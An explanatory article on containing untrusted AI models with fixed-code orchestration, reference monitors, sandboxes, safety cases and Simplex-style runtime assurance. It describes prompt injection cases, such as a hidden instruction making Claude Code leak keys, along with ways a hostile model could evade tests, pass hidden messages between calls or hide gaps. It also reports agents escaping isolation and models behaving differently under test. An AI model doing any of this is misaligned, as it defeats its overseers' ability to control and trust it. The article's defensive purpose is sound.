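# Running untrusted AI models inside fixed code

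## What does it mean to run an untrusted AI model inside fixed code?

Running an untrusted AI model inside fixed code lets people use a capable model without relying on it to behave well. Programmers write ordinary software that sets the steps of a job and their order in advance. The model carries out some of those steps, each small and bounded. Something the designers trust more, such as a person, a simpler model or a set of tests, checks the result before it takes effect.

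Companies have been giving AI models more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the deployment of AI systems that act on their own increased sharply during 2025, and that these systems became more autonomous over the same period.

### Models, harnesses and orchestrators

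A language model is a program that takes text in and produces text out. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model by itself has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It can write a request to use a tool, such as "open this file", but other software has to carry out the request. That software is the harness. It calls the model, passes it information and performs its actions. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools in this way, usually over many steps. NIST, the United States standards agency, gives a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describing an agent as a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Some writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness".

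The orchestrator is the code or model that decides which step comes next, who does it, what they see and when the work stops. Hugging Face uses the term more narrowly, for a controller that coordinates several agents. In fixed-code orchestration, the orchestrator is code that a programmer wrote in advance, and models only fill in individual steps. In model-driven orchestration, a model chooses the steps as the work proceeds. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls these "workflows" and "agents" respectively.

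An untrusted model is a capable model that the designers assume might act against them. A trusted model is usually weaker, and the designers are willing to assume it will not deliberately act against them. Both labels are assumptions rather than measurements.

### The same bug, fixed twice

Suppose that a website lets people log in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, has a fault of this kind as a sample task. Under fixed-code orchestration, a programmer might write a short program with four steps:

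1. Draft. The program sends the untrusted model the bug report and the two files that handle logins, and asks for a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. The model has no tools and can only return text.
2. Check. The program refuses any patch that touches other files. It runs a static analyser, a tool that looks for known kinds of fault without executing the code. Then it passes the patch to a trusted model with one question: does every change serve the bug report?
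3. Test. The program applies the patch to a copy of the website that has no connection to the real one, and runs tests that the untrusted model did not write and cannot edit. A login with an empty password must fail, a login with no password at all must fail, and whatever worked before must still work.
4. Accept or reject. A patch that passes everything goes to an engineer for approval. Otherwise the program discards it and asks for another. After three failures it hands the bug to the engineer.

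Anthropic's guide to building agents describes the general pattern, a chain of model calls with programmatic checks between them. The guide presents this pattern as a way to improve accuracy, since each call becomes an easier task. Protecting against an untrusted model is a separate use of the same structure.

Under model-driven orchestration, the harness gives the model the bug report and tools for searching, reading and editing files, running commands and calling other models. The model opens some files, decides where the fault lies, edits the code, runs some tests, may write new ones, and stops when it judges the bug fixed. The advantage is that the model can go and look if the fault turns out to be in a third file, whereas the fixed program will fail three times and give up. Anthropic recommends a model as orchestrator for this kind of work, where nobody can predict how many files need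 changing. It also warns that with such agents "you must have some level of trust in its decision-making". The designer of the fixed program has chosen not to assume that trust.

Between the two versions, these decisions move from code to model:

| Decision | Fixed-code orchestration | Model-driven orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Which step comes next | The order in the program | The model, after each result |
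| What the model sees | The bug report and two files | Whatever it opens |
| Which files may change | The two login files | Any file within reach of its tools |
| Whether another model reads the patch | Always | If the model asks for it |
| Which tests count | The engineer's | Those the model runs or writes |
| When a person comes in | At approval, or after three failures | When the model asks |
| What follows a failure | Discard and retry | Whatever repair the model tries |
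| When work stops | After approval or the third failure | When the model declares the job done |

In the documentation for its agent-building software, Microsoft asks developers to choose whether "the model" or "the developer" makes four of these decisions: what the next subtask is, whether to involve another agent, when to ask a human, and how to handle partial failure. Microsoft describes the two arrangements as ends of a spectrum and says that most systems in real use combine them. For instance, a team could let the model work freely in a copy of the website and still put the finished patch through the check, the tests and the engineer. Even an agent with a lot of freedom usually has some limit set in the harness, such as a maximum number of steps.

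Another difference is that the fixed program reads the test results itself, while an engineer who relies on the model's closing summary has only the model's word for them. The testing guide separates an agent's transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Three techniques are common in this field, and all of them could be used in the example. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model or a person examines an untrusted model's output before it takes effect, as the trusted model does in the check and the engineer does at the end. In trusted editing, a trusted model revises that output before anyone uses it. In the example, it would keep the repair and cut anything in the patch that the bug report does not call for. Decomposition splits a task into subtasks that separate model calls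 solve. One call might locate the faulty line, and another, which sees only that line and its surroundings, might write the replacement. The planner is the component that writes the list of subtasks and assigns them. The programmer has already done this planning in the fixed version, while the model does it in the model-driven version.

### Why assume the worst?

A designer could instead try to measure a model's honesty by placing it in a thousand situations where it would benefit from cheating and counting how often it cheats. The count would describe the model's behaviour under test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Dishonesty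 could go undetected too, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well then and differently elsewhere.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably show how it reached its answer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) cites experiments in which language models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

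Even an accurate average rate of harmful output would not make it safe to accept a model's work unchecked. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of a model's patches is harmful. A company that accepts a thousand of them without checking has about a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one harmful patch (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This calculation assumes that harmful patches occur at random. A model working against its users might instead wait for a patch that could do a lot of damage and would get little checking, so the average would be a poor guide to the cases that matter most.

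*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan as two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that has the intended goals. They then design the surrounding system to limit the damage if the training failed. To do this, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, a long-standing problem in computer security. The model works inside the organisation, but its access is restricted and every action is logged. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised tasks than human employees, which would let designers give each system narrower permissions. A model that drafts a login patch, for example, needs no network connection or access to the customer database.

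These precautions are not evidence that a particular model is hostile. If the model is benign, they take time and money and protect only against its mistakes. A designer does not need to assume that a model is hostile if it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of early 2025, but added that it might stop applying soon.

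### Supervising a stronger system with weaker ones

Someone or something still has to judge what the untrusted model produces. People can do this, but they are slow. Shah and colleagues observe that supervision becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than its overseer, especially when it works at machine speed and scale.

The Singapore Consensus uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its developers have built it and intervening where needed. This includes research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that less capable systems could oversee more capable ones. For example, designers can give the weaker overseer more computing resources or have several highly capable systems debate each other, though Bengio and colleagues caution that such methods might not work for systems well beyond human ability. They list several open problems, including how to monitor "untrusted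 smarter systems" with a combination of people and relatively trusted weaker systems. The login program does this on a small scale, with a weaker model reading the patch and an engineer backing it up.

They also identify a central gap in the approach, which is that nobody has verified whether the overseeing AIs are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended. This gap matters more as AI companies hand more of their own research, including safety oversight, to AI. Shah and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a monitoring model may itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. The label "trusted" therefore rests largely on assumption. Designers tend to give the trusted role to a weaker model partly because it is less likely to have the skill to deceive them, but a weaker model is also a poorer judge of a stronger model's code.

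Fixed code narrows this gap but doesn't close it. It enforces the order of the steps and the rule that a patch may touch only two files, whatever any model does. But it mostly can't guarantee that a change inside those files is a good one, because that is a matter of judgement. If the trusted model in the check step gave a dishonest answer, the file rule and the tests would still work, but the model's review of the patch would be worthless.

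The Singapore Consensus also cautions that methods for overseeing very capable systems can help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. Progress in oversight therefore does not automatically improve safety.

### Safety and usefulness

Designers balance safety against usefulness. Safety is how rarely a harmful action takes effect, and each experiment measures it differently. Usefulness is how much of the intended work gets done, at what quality and cost. A login program that rejected every patch would be perfectly safe but useless, while one that accepted every patch would be exactly as useful and as safe as the model.

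Most design choices affect both quantities. For example, if the model writes a good patch 75 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the rule that allows three attempts raises the chance of at least one good patch to about 98 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because attempts by one model often fail in the same way. Each retry also creates another chance for a bad patch to pass the checks.

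Shah and colleagues want researchers to measure such trade-offs and find designs that improve one quantity without worsening the other. Anthropic (2026), replying to NIST's request, argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the task directly. This is hard to dispute, even though Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in their freedom. The argument applies less to fixed code, where tests and a trusted model can do most of the checking.

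### Three different tests

The evidence comes from several fields. Runtime assurance is a branch of engineering concerned with how a simple component can keep a complex one within safe bounds. Software security provides methods for limiting what a program can access. Researchers in scalable oversight study whether weak judges can supervise strong systems, and experiments on agent orchestration compare ways of dividing and directing the work. So far, views on how well the older fields apply here rest partly on opinion. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among respondents to NIST that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

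Experiments in these fields may test a system against accidental errors, an outside attacker, or a model that deliberately works against its users. A good result in one of these tests does not mean the system will do well in the others.

In the login example, an accidental error would be a patch that handles an empty password but not a missing one. A decent set of tests will probably catch that mistake, because it isn't designed to evade them. Shah and colleagues say that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce such harm. But accidents can be subtler. Anthropic describes an agent that is told to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all that fit either. Another agent has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters. Both agents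 stay within their permissions, and neither case involves an attacker or a malfunction.

An outside attacker works through what the model reads. In prompt injection, someone plants text there that the model then obeys as an instruction. For example, if the public can file bug reports, someone could use one to tell the model to change something else as well. This can work even if the model isn't hostile. Because the attacker controls only the input, one possible defence is information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses code to restrict where that data may go.

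A deliberately hostile model can tailor a patch to whatever it knows or guesses about the checks. A test suite that stops nine in ten accidental errors may therefore stop a smaller share of hostile patches.

Published categories do not exactly match this division. Shah and colleagues use "misuse" for a user with bad intent, who is not the stranger filing the bug report, and their "misalignment" includes models that knowingly cause harm without trying to hide it. NIST's category for models that harm security without any adversarial input includes both models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that meet a goal as literally stated but miss its purpose. What an experiment shows therefore depends on its setup.

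Researchers generally need a stand-in for a hostile model. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, a red team (a group that plays the adversary) trains or instructs a model to attempt a harmless substitute for real harm, and the researchers observe how often it succeeds. The success rate depends on how hard the red team tried and on whether a model made to misbehave acts like one that does so on its own.

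## What does fixed code guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

A programmer who writes a loop to run eight times can count on it running eight times. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their case for fixed-code orchestration on this reliability. They argue that most agent software puts the model in charge of repeating, branching, ordering and stopping, although programming languages already do all of that with perfect reliability. They want the program to handle these steps and call the model only where a step needs reasoning or writing.

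### Who runs the loop?

One example task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one, and write a report once all eight summaries exist. In code, a three-line loop handles the sequence and calls the model once per page for the summary. If a model runs the sequence instead, it chooses what to do next after every page, so it may fetch the first page again, skip the fifth or stop early.

These slips come from how language models produce text. A model samples its output from a probability distribution, even when that output is a decision such as "fetch page five". A good model nearly always decides correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because the most likely answer can still be wrong, and the model will then give that wrong answer every time.

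Fixed code can also enforce rules, such as a rule that a certain check must run before anything writes to a file. Under model-driven orchestration, the designer can put this rule in the prompt, and the model will usually follow it. Qi and colleagues consider a set of instructions with more than twenty such rules, covering things like file names and the order of writing. Citing earlier studies, they argue that a model follows some of the rules but stops following others within a few steps, and that beyond some point each new rule competes with the rest for the model's attention. Under fixed-code orchestration, the rule doesn't need to be in the prompt, because the program itself runs the check before writing the file.

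The paper traces three common failures of long-running agents to the same cause. An agent may report a bug as fixed before the tests have run, abandon a correct diagnosis because the latest test failed, or lose an early finding when the harness has to shorten its growing record of past steps. In the paper's design, code also decides what each call reads. A call gets the material of the larger steps that contain it and a short summary of related steps that have finished, so the amount of text depends on how deeply the steps nest rather than on how many have run.

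The program can prompt the model to choose the next stage and then branch on the answer. For an open-ended job, such as exploring code for security problems, the program can set a step limit and stopping conditions while the model picks each step. The guarantee is then weaker, because the job will end within the limit but nobody knows in advance what the model will examine.

Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better orchestrator for exploratory work with no known structure. They did not set out to contain a hostile model, and their evidence, including a strong benchmark result for their own agent, concerns models that make ordinary mistakes.

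### Random errors and deliberate ones

Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a model makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time, and each decision is independent. The chance of getting all eight web pages right is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. Over 100 steps, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model with a tenth of the error rate would get through 100 steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time. Better models can do longer jobs, but the chance of a perfect run still falls as the job gets longer.

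These figures are rough even for unintentional mistakes. An agent that skips the fifth page may notice and go back for it. Errors also tend to cluster, because some jobs confuse a model repeatedly and others not at all, so flawless runs are more common than the multiplication suggests.

Fixed code also removes only some errors. It can guarantee that a loop producing 100 summaries runs exactly 100 times, but if each summary has a 99 per cent chance of being accurate, the chance that all of them are accurate is about 37 per cent.

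The calculation does not work for a model that fails on purpose, because such a model can choose the step at which it fails. The calculation treats 99 per cent as a fixed property of every step, like the chance that a machine part will last another day.

Remedies for random error also work much less well against a hostile model. A short job leaves less room for accidents, but a hostile model may need only one step to do harm if that step is the payment. Taking the majority answer from three copies of a model removes many random mistakes, because two copies are unlikely to make the same mistake, but three copies of a hostile model could all give the same harmful answer.

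If the code sets a loop to run eight times, it runs eight times whether the model is accurate, careless or hostile. This guarantee is the main attraction of fixed code for anyone who doesn't trust the model, but it holds only if the model cannot change the program or act outside it. Qi and colleagues state that the model cannot alter the program's path, yet they let it use "any tool, prompt, or skill the task calls for" at each step. If one of those tools can edit files on the machine that runs the program, the model could rewrite the loop.

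### The reference monitor

Computer security has dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because operating systems have to run programs that nobody has vetted. The standard solution is a reference monitor, a component that stands between an untrusted program and everything the program could affect, and allows or refuses each request according to a written policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, applies the idea to AI agents. The model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the monitor checks each of its requests to open a file, run a command or send a message against the policy.

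A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- **It is always invoked.** Every request goes through the monitor, with no exceptions. In the login example from the previous section, the program checks which files a patch touches before applying it. If the model also had a command line that could edit files, that check would no longer cover every change.
- **It is tamper-proof.** The untrusted program cannot alter the monitor or its policy. The login program meets this requirement only if the model cannot edit the list of permitted files.
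- **It is small enough to verify.** Someone must be able to examine the whole monitor and establish that it works. An engineer can do this for twenty lines of code that compare file names with a list.

A reference monitor must be small enough to verify, which rules out a language model because nobody can establish how one will respond to every possible input. The trusted model that reads patches in the login program is a useful reviewer but not a reference monitor. The code that doesn't continue until the reviewer answers could be one.

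The position paper treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor itself. The monitor must safely handle any request that can reach it, including a malformed one meant to crash it, just as an operating system's core must handle requests from a hostile program. The monitor also depends on other software. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In an agent system, this includes the monitor, its policy, the operating system underneath, and any sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine. An operating system may have millions of lines of code, so even a very short monitor depends on a lot of code that its designer has not verified.

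A working monitor refuses a forbidden request in the same way whether the model made a mistake, obeyed a prompt injection or meant harm. No test of the model's character can offer that advantage. The position paper claims that its requirements cover all three cases, but the eleven real attacks it analyses all involve outside attackers. It argues that established security principles could have prevented those attacks. That argument is based on the record of the attacks, not on rebuilding the systems and repeating them.

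### Least privilege

A monitor that perfectly enforces a policy is of little use if the policy allows everything. Under the principle of least privilege, the policy should give each component only the permissions its task requires. Android, for example, stops one app from reading files that belong to another.

Fixed code makes this principle easier to follow. A phone app does a known set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when someone installs it. The position paper points out that an agent's needs depend on what its user asks for and can change during the work, so the list is hard to write in advance. A programmer who has written out the steps can list the permissions each one needs, much as the app developer can. In the login program, drafting needs two files, testing needs a copy of the website, and only the last step needs permission to change the real website.

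By the paper's count, excessive permissions contributed to at least six of the eleven attacks. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. A hidden instruction in a code file could then make the agent send out the access keys of a developer using it. The approval system worked as configured, and the error was in its list of exceptions.

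### A $10,000 refund on a $149 order

Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a customer-support agent Google has published, which combines several of these ideas. In normal use, the agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short script to calculate the restocking deduction, records the refund in a database, and sends a confirmation.

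In the demonstration attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. The customer also tells it to run code that reveals the server's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. An agent that shares a database connection with other software and runs code without isolation could issue the refund and reveal the keys.

A line in the prompt that forbids refunds above the value of the order is not a security boundary in Google's view, because a prompt injection can override it and a model update can change how the model responds to it. Google's design puts three protections outside the model: a gateway, a sandbox and signed database records.

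The gateway is code with fixed rules that checks the messages going into the model and the actions coming out. Its limit on transaction amounts can stop the $10,000 refund even if the customer has persuaded the model. The gateway also looks for credit card numbers, secrets and a list of phrases that people use to make models ignore their instructions. The phrase search is weaker than the transaction limit because a customer can get past it with wording that isn't on the list.

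The protection depends on the limit the programmer wrote. A flat limit of $500 would let through a $450 refund on a $149 order. A limit equal to the order's price would stop that, but it would still allow a full refund for goods the customer never sent back. To catch this, the gateway would need to check a record of returned parcels.

The sandbox runs the model's script without a network connection, limits its memory and processor use, and stops it after five seconds. A malicious script therefore cannot send keys to an outside server or run for ever. But the sandbox does not check the script's arithmetic. Suppose the shop deducts 15 per cent for restocking, so the correct refund is $126.65. If the script returns $149 instead, it will still run, and the gateway will accept the result because it doesn't exceed the price.

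Each agent uses a cryptographic key to sign the changes it makes to the database, which verifies the signature before accepting them. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database itself, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. Signatures alone would not stop the attack in the demonstration, because an agent that fell for the customer's message would sign the $10,000 refund itself, and the signature would be genuine. A valid signature shows which agent made a change and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the change was right.

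Google built the example around an outside attacker, and Help Net Security gives no figures for how often attacks fail. The same protections would also restrict a hostile model, but it could still do damage within the limits. Waiving the $22.35 deduction on 1,000 refunds would cost the shop $22,350, more than twice the amount in the demonstration, even though no payment would exceed the price of its order. The simplest remedy is to calculate the deduction in ordinary code, because a percentage deduction is a fixed formula. The model could still read the customer's message and work out which item it concerns.

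### What a permitted step can contain

The refund and login examples have similar gaps. In the table below, the middle column lists what code can guarantee, and the last column lists what requires another kind of evidence.

| Matter | What code can secure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The tests run before the engineer sees the patch | Whether the tests look for the right faults |
| Number | The model receives each of the eight web pages once | Whether its summaries are accurate |
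| Permissions | The patch changes only the two login files | Whether it improves them |
| Review | A trusted model has returned a verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
| Limits | No refund exceeds the price of the order | Whether the shop owes the customer a refund |

It is useful to know that a check ran, even without knowing whether it ran well. Qi and colleagues give the example of a program that sends each changed file to a separate model call for review. If a call stalls or returns nonsense, the program can try again, use a stronger model or mark the file as unreviewed. A model that managed the whole review could skip the file and still write a confident summary.

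Code can also judge content when a programmer can define a good answer exactly. It can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order or that the figures in an invoice add up to the total. It can't confirm that "this patch makes the login page safer", because nobody has a complete definition of that. Tests cover part of the definition. A test can show that the page rejects an empty password, but not that the patch has no other effects.

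Another option is to restrict what the model may return. If the program accepts only "approve" or "decline" from a model that reviews refund requests, the model cannot insert malicious code into the system, but it can still approve the wrong refund. This restriction also limits the model's usefulness, because people usually want a capable model for output that doesn't fit into two words.

Code can enforce a policy without fail even if the policy doesn't match what its writers intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this mismatch as an unsolved research problem. The paper's guarantees apply to the policy as written, so someone still has to establish that it matches what the users and the organisation want.

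### Faults in the surrounding code

A harness is a program, so it can have bugs. The position paper describes how an administrator can undermine a monitor by making the policy too loose, a developer by introducing a fault that lets some requests through unchecked, and a user by approving a request without understanding it. In September 2026, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet during training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

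Such faults matter more if the model is hostile. Suppose the login program compares only file names and ignores their folders. A patch could then change a file with the same name in another folder. An honest model would rarely do this, so the fault might go unnoticed for years, but a hostile model with some knowledge of the harness could look for it. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weaker evidence of protection against hostility than of protection against accidents.

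A related problem is that tools with broad permissions are hard to monitor. It's much easier to supply narrow tools than to monitor the use of broad ones, because a monitor checks each request in the terms the designer used to define the tool. If the tool is "issue a refund for this order", the monitor can compare the amount with the price. If the tool is "run this command", a single permission covers thousands of different actions, and the monitor must determine what each command would do.

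It is harder to say what fixed code guarantees when model-written code becomes part of the system. Google's agent writes a script, runs it once in a sandbox and uses only the result. Qi and colleagues let a model write new functions for the program itself. The program accepts a function only after it passes the tests, and from then on runs it like any other step. They prefer storing an improvement as code because it will then take effect every time, whereas a model may not follow advice in a prompt.

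The same permanence is a risk when the model is untrusted. The program guarantees that the function will run, but the tests show only that it behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried. A hostile model could write a function that works on likely test inputs and does harm on a rare one. Once the program adopts that function, the harmful behaviour is part of the fixed code. A designer can reduce the danger by keeping adopted functions in a sandbox and out of the code that enforces permissions.

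Models may also write the enforcing code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If an untrusted model wrote the reference monitor, the monitor would be only as trustworthy as its review. The old requirement that the monitor be small helps here, because an engineer can read twenty lines carefully, whether a person or a model wrote them.

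For larger policies, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. The proof holds even if a hostile model wrote the software, as long as the tool that checks the proof is sound. The specification still has to come from someone the designers trust.

### Calls that are supposed to be separate

Designs with several model calls often depend on preventing the calls from communicating. For example, if one call drafts a patch and another reviews it, the review is more useful when the two cannot coordinate. Even if each call starts with an empty memory, two calls can communicate through anything that one can write and the other can read, such as a shared folder, a database or a comment in the code under review.

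Some of these channels are part of the design. In Qi and colleagues' arrangement, a finished step leaves a short summary that later calls can read. The summary keeps those calls short and is harmless if the model is honest, but a hostile model could use it to pass messages from one call to the next. A programmer could replace the summary with a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list, which would leave less room for both hidden instructions and useful detail.

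Stored memory can also carry instructions between conversations. One attack in the position paper used a fault in the ChatGPT desktop app that let text in an untrusted document enter the app's long-term memory and affect what the app did with all the user's later conversations. An outside attacker was responsible, but a model that can write to such a memory could also use it to carry instructions.

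In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got past their isolation and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows that isolation is an assumption designers have to test.

OpenAI's changes afterwards, as Help Net Security lists them, follow the principle of least privilege quite closely. The company reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, tightened network restrictions and strengthened the isolation of untrusted code. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

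OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and communicate with agents they should be isolated from. These attempts provide better evidence than reading the design, because they also test connections the designers forgot about. But a failed attempt shows only that these models did not find a way out, and a stronger model might. An untrusted model might also hide a gap it found. OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

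### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Every guarantee in this field depends on assumptions, which people can test only if someone has written them down. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power write them down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

A small safety case for the login program might claim that no patch reaches the real website without an engineer's approval. The argument would be that only the approval step has the key needed to change the website. The evidence would include a search for other copies of the key and a record of failed attempts to change the website without the key. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then say which part is weak.

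*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wants the documents to eventually reach the standard of safety cases, but calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

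The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's main technical measures for alignment, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, developers should correct training tasks that reward a model for cheating and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them. For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the training run, and every service the model could touch. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them. For monitoring, a live system should catch as many harmful actions as possible and alert a person on duty. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

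Other measures concern the people who approve the training. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague should look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team should have to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the claims. After a serious incident, the company should look for the cause and publish what it finds.

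IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, adds that developers should be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data or grading other models. The concern about separate calls also applies to training, where one model's output can influence another long after the first has stopped running.

Some of OpenAI's proposals would work as fixed code, and others depend on judgement. Code can guarantee the proposed automatic pause of a training run when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. It cannot guarantee that the monitoring system will raise an alert, or that a senior leader with a veto will use that veto when a pause would be expensive. OpenAI also proposes to use performance reviews to hold leaders accountable for the runs they are responsible for, though the company would still be reviewing its own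 leaders.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the proposal a good aspirational list and thinks fully implementing it would be a large improvement. He doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

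*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by contrast, does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if the monitor stops it. Each view suits a different purpose. A blocked attempt shows that the monitor worked, but it is also evidence about what the model will try next time, when the monitor may have a gap. An operator who counts only the harm that got through would miss that evidence.

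By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. It had also built a system called Control Room that can stop its research models. The Insider reports that each research job has its own identifier and that the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before giving an output. If Control Room fails, frontier research models get no permission and stop. OpenAI also continuously looks for models running outside the system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that the control is in the shared software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

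This resembles a reference monitor in that the shared software requests permission without leaving the choice to the research team or the model, and searching for models outside the system is a way to make sure this always happens. The resemblance is limited, partly because the software reuses recent permissions for a short time, so a stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce this delay to zero. More importantly, Control Room only decides whether a job may continue. A person or another model watching the first one has to order the stop, and the order will come too late if neither recognises what the model is doing.

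## How can a simple trusted component supervise a stronger untrusted one?

Control engineers have a good way to tell in time when a machine needs stopping, at least when they can measure the danger. They let a complicated controller run the machine and have a much simpler component take over before an accident becomes unavoidable.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive. Auto GCAS can't fly a mission. It only calculates when this one manoeuvre must start and then performs it.

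### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the general design the Simplex architecture. A controller, in this field, is whatever turns readings about a machine into commands such as "brake" or "turn left". Simplex has four parts:

1. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. It might be a neural network. In the F-16 it was the pilot.
2. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as braking. Engineers prove in advance that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over under certain conditions. Those conditions make up the recoverable region.
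3. A monitor reads the machine's position and speed and predicts where the advanced controller's next command would take it.
4. A switching rule lets the command through if the machine would still be in the recoverable region afterwards. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

The rule should let a command through only if the safe controller can still keep the machine safe afterward. This is stricter than checking that the command won't cause an immediate accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is too late to brake.

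*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the recoverable region with a rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The rover is recoverable as long as that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Suppose the rover is 3 metres from a wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The advanced controller issues a command to accelerate for half a second. The rover would then be 1.75 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and would need 2.25 metres to stop. The rule blocks the command, even though the rover would not have hit the wall yet. Holding the same speed for half a second would leave 2 metres to the wall and a stopping distance of 1 metre, so the rule would allow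 that.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the design as separating capability from authority. The safe controller is much less capable than the advanced one so that engineers can analyse it. Its only task is to keep the machine safe, so it doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job.

### Why the machine stays safe

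The proof goes one step at a time, starting with the machine in the recoverable region. If the rule lets the advanced controller's command through, the monitor has already checked that the machine will still be in the region. If the safe controller acts instead, the machine stays in the region because the engineers defined the region that way. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the machine never leaves the region. Since no state in the region is an accident, no accident happens.

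This argument holds even if the advanced controller is careless, broken or hostile. A reference monitor has the same advantage, but it can only refuse requests, and an aircraft in a dive also needs something to pull it up.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they replace that controller. They still advise having some confidence in the advanced controller. The proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and no longer applies if the real machine behaves very differently. If a wet floor halved its braking power, the rover in the example would need 2 metres to stop, which is all the room it would have left after holding its speed.

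The monitor also needs correct readings. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS checks the components it relies on and does not activate if one has failed.

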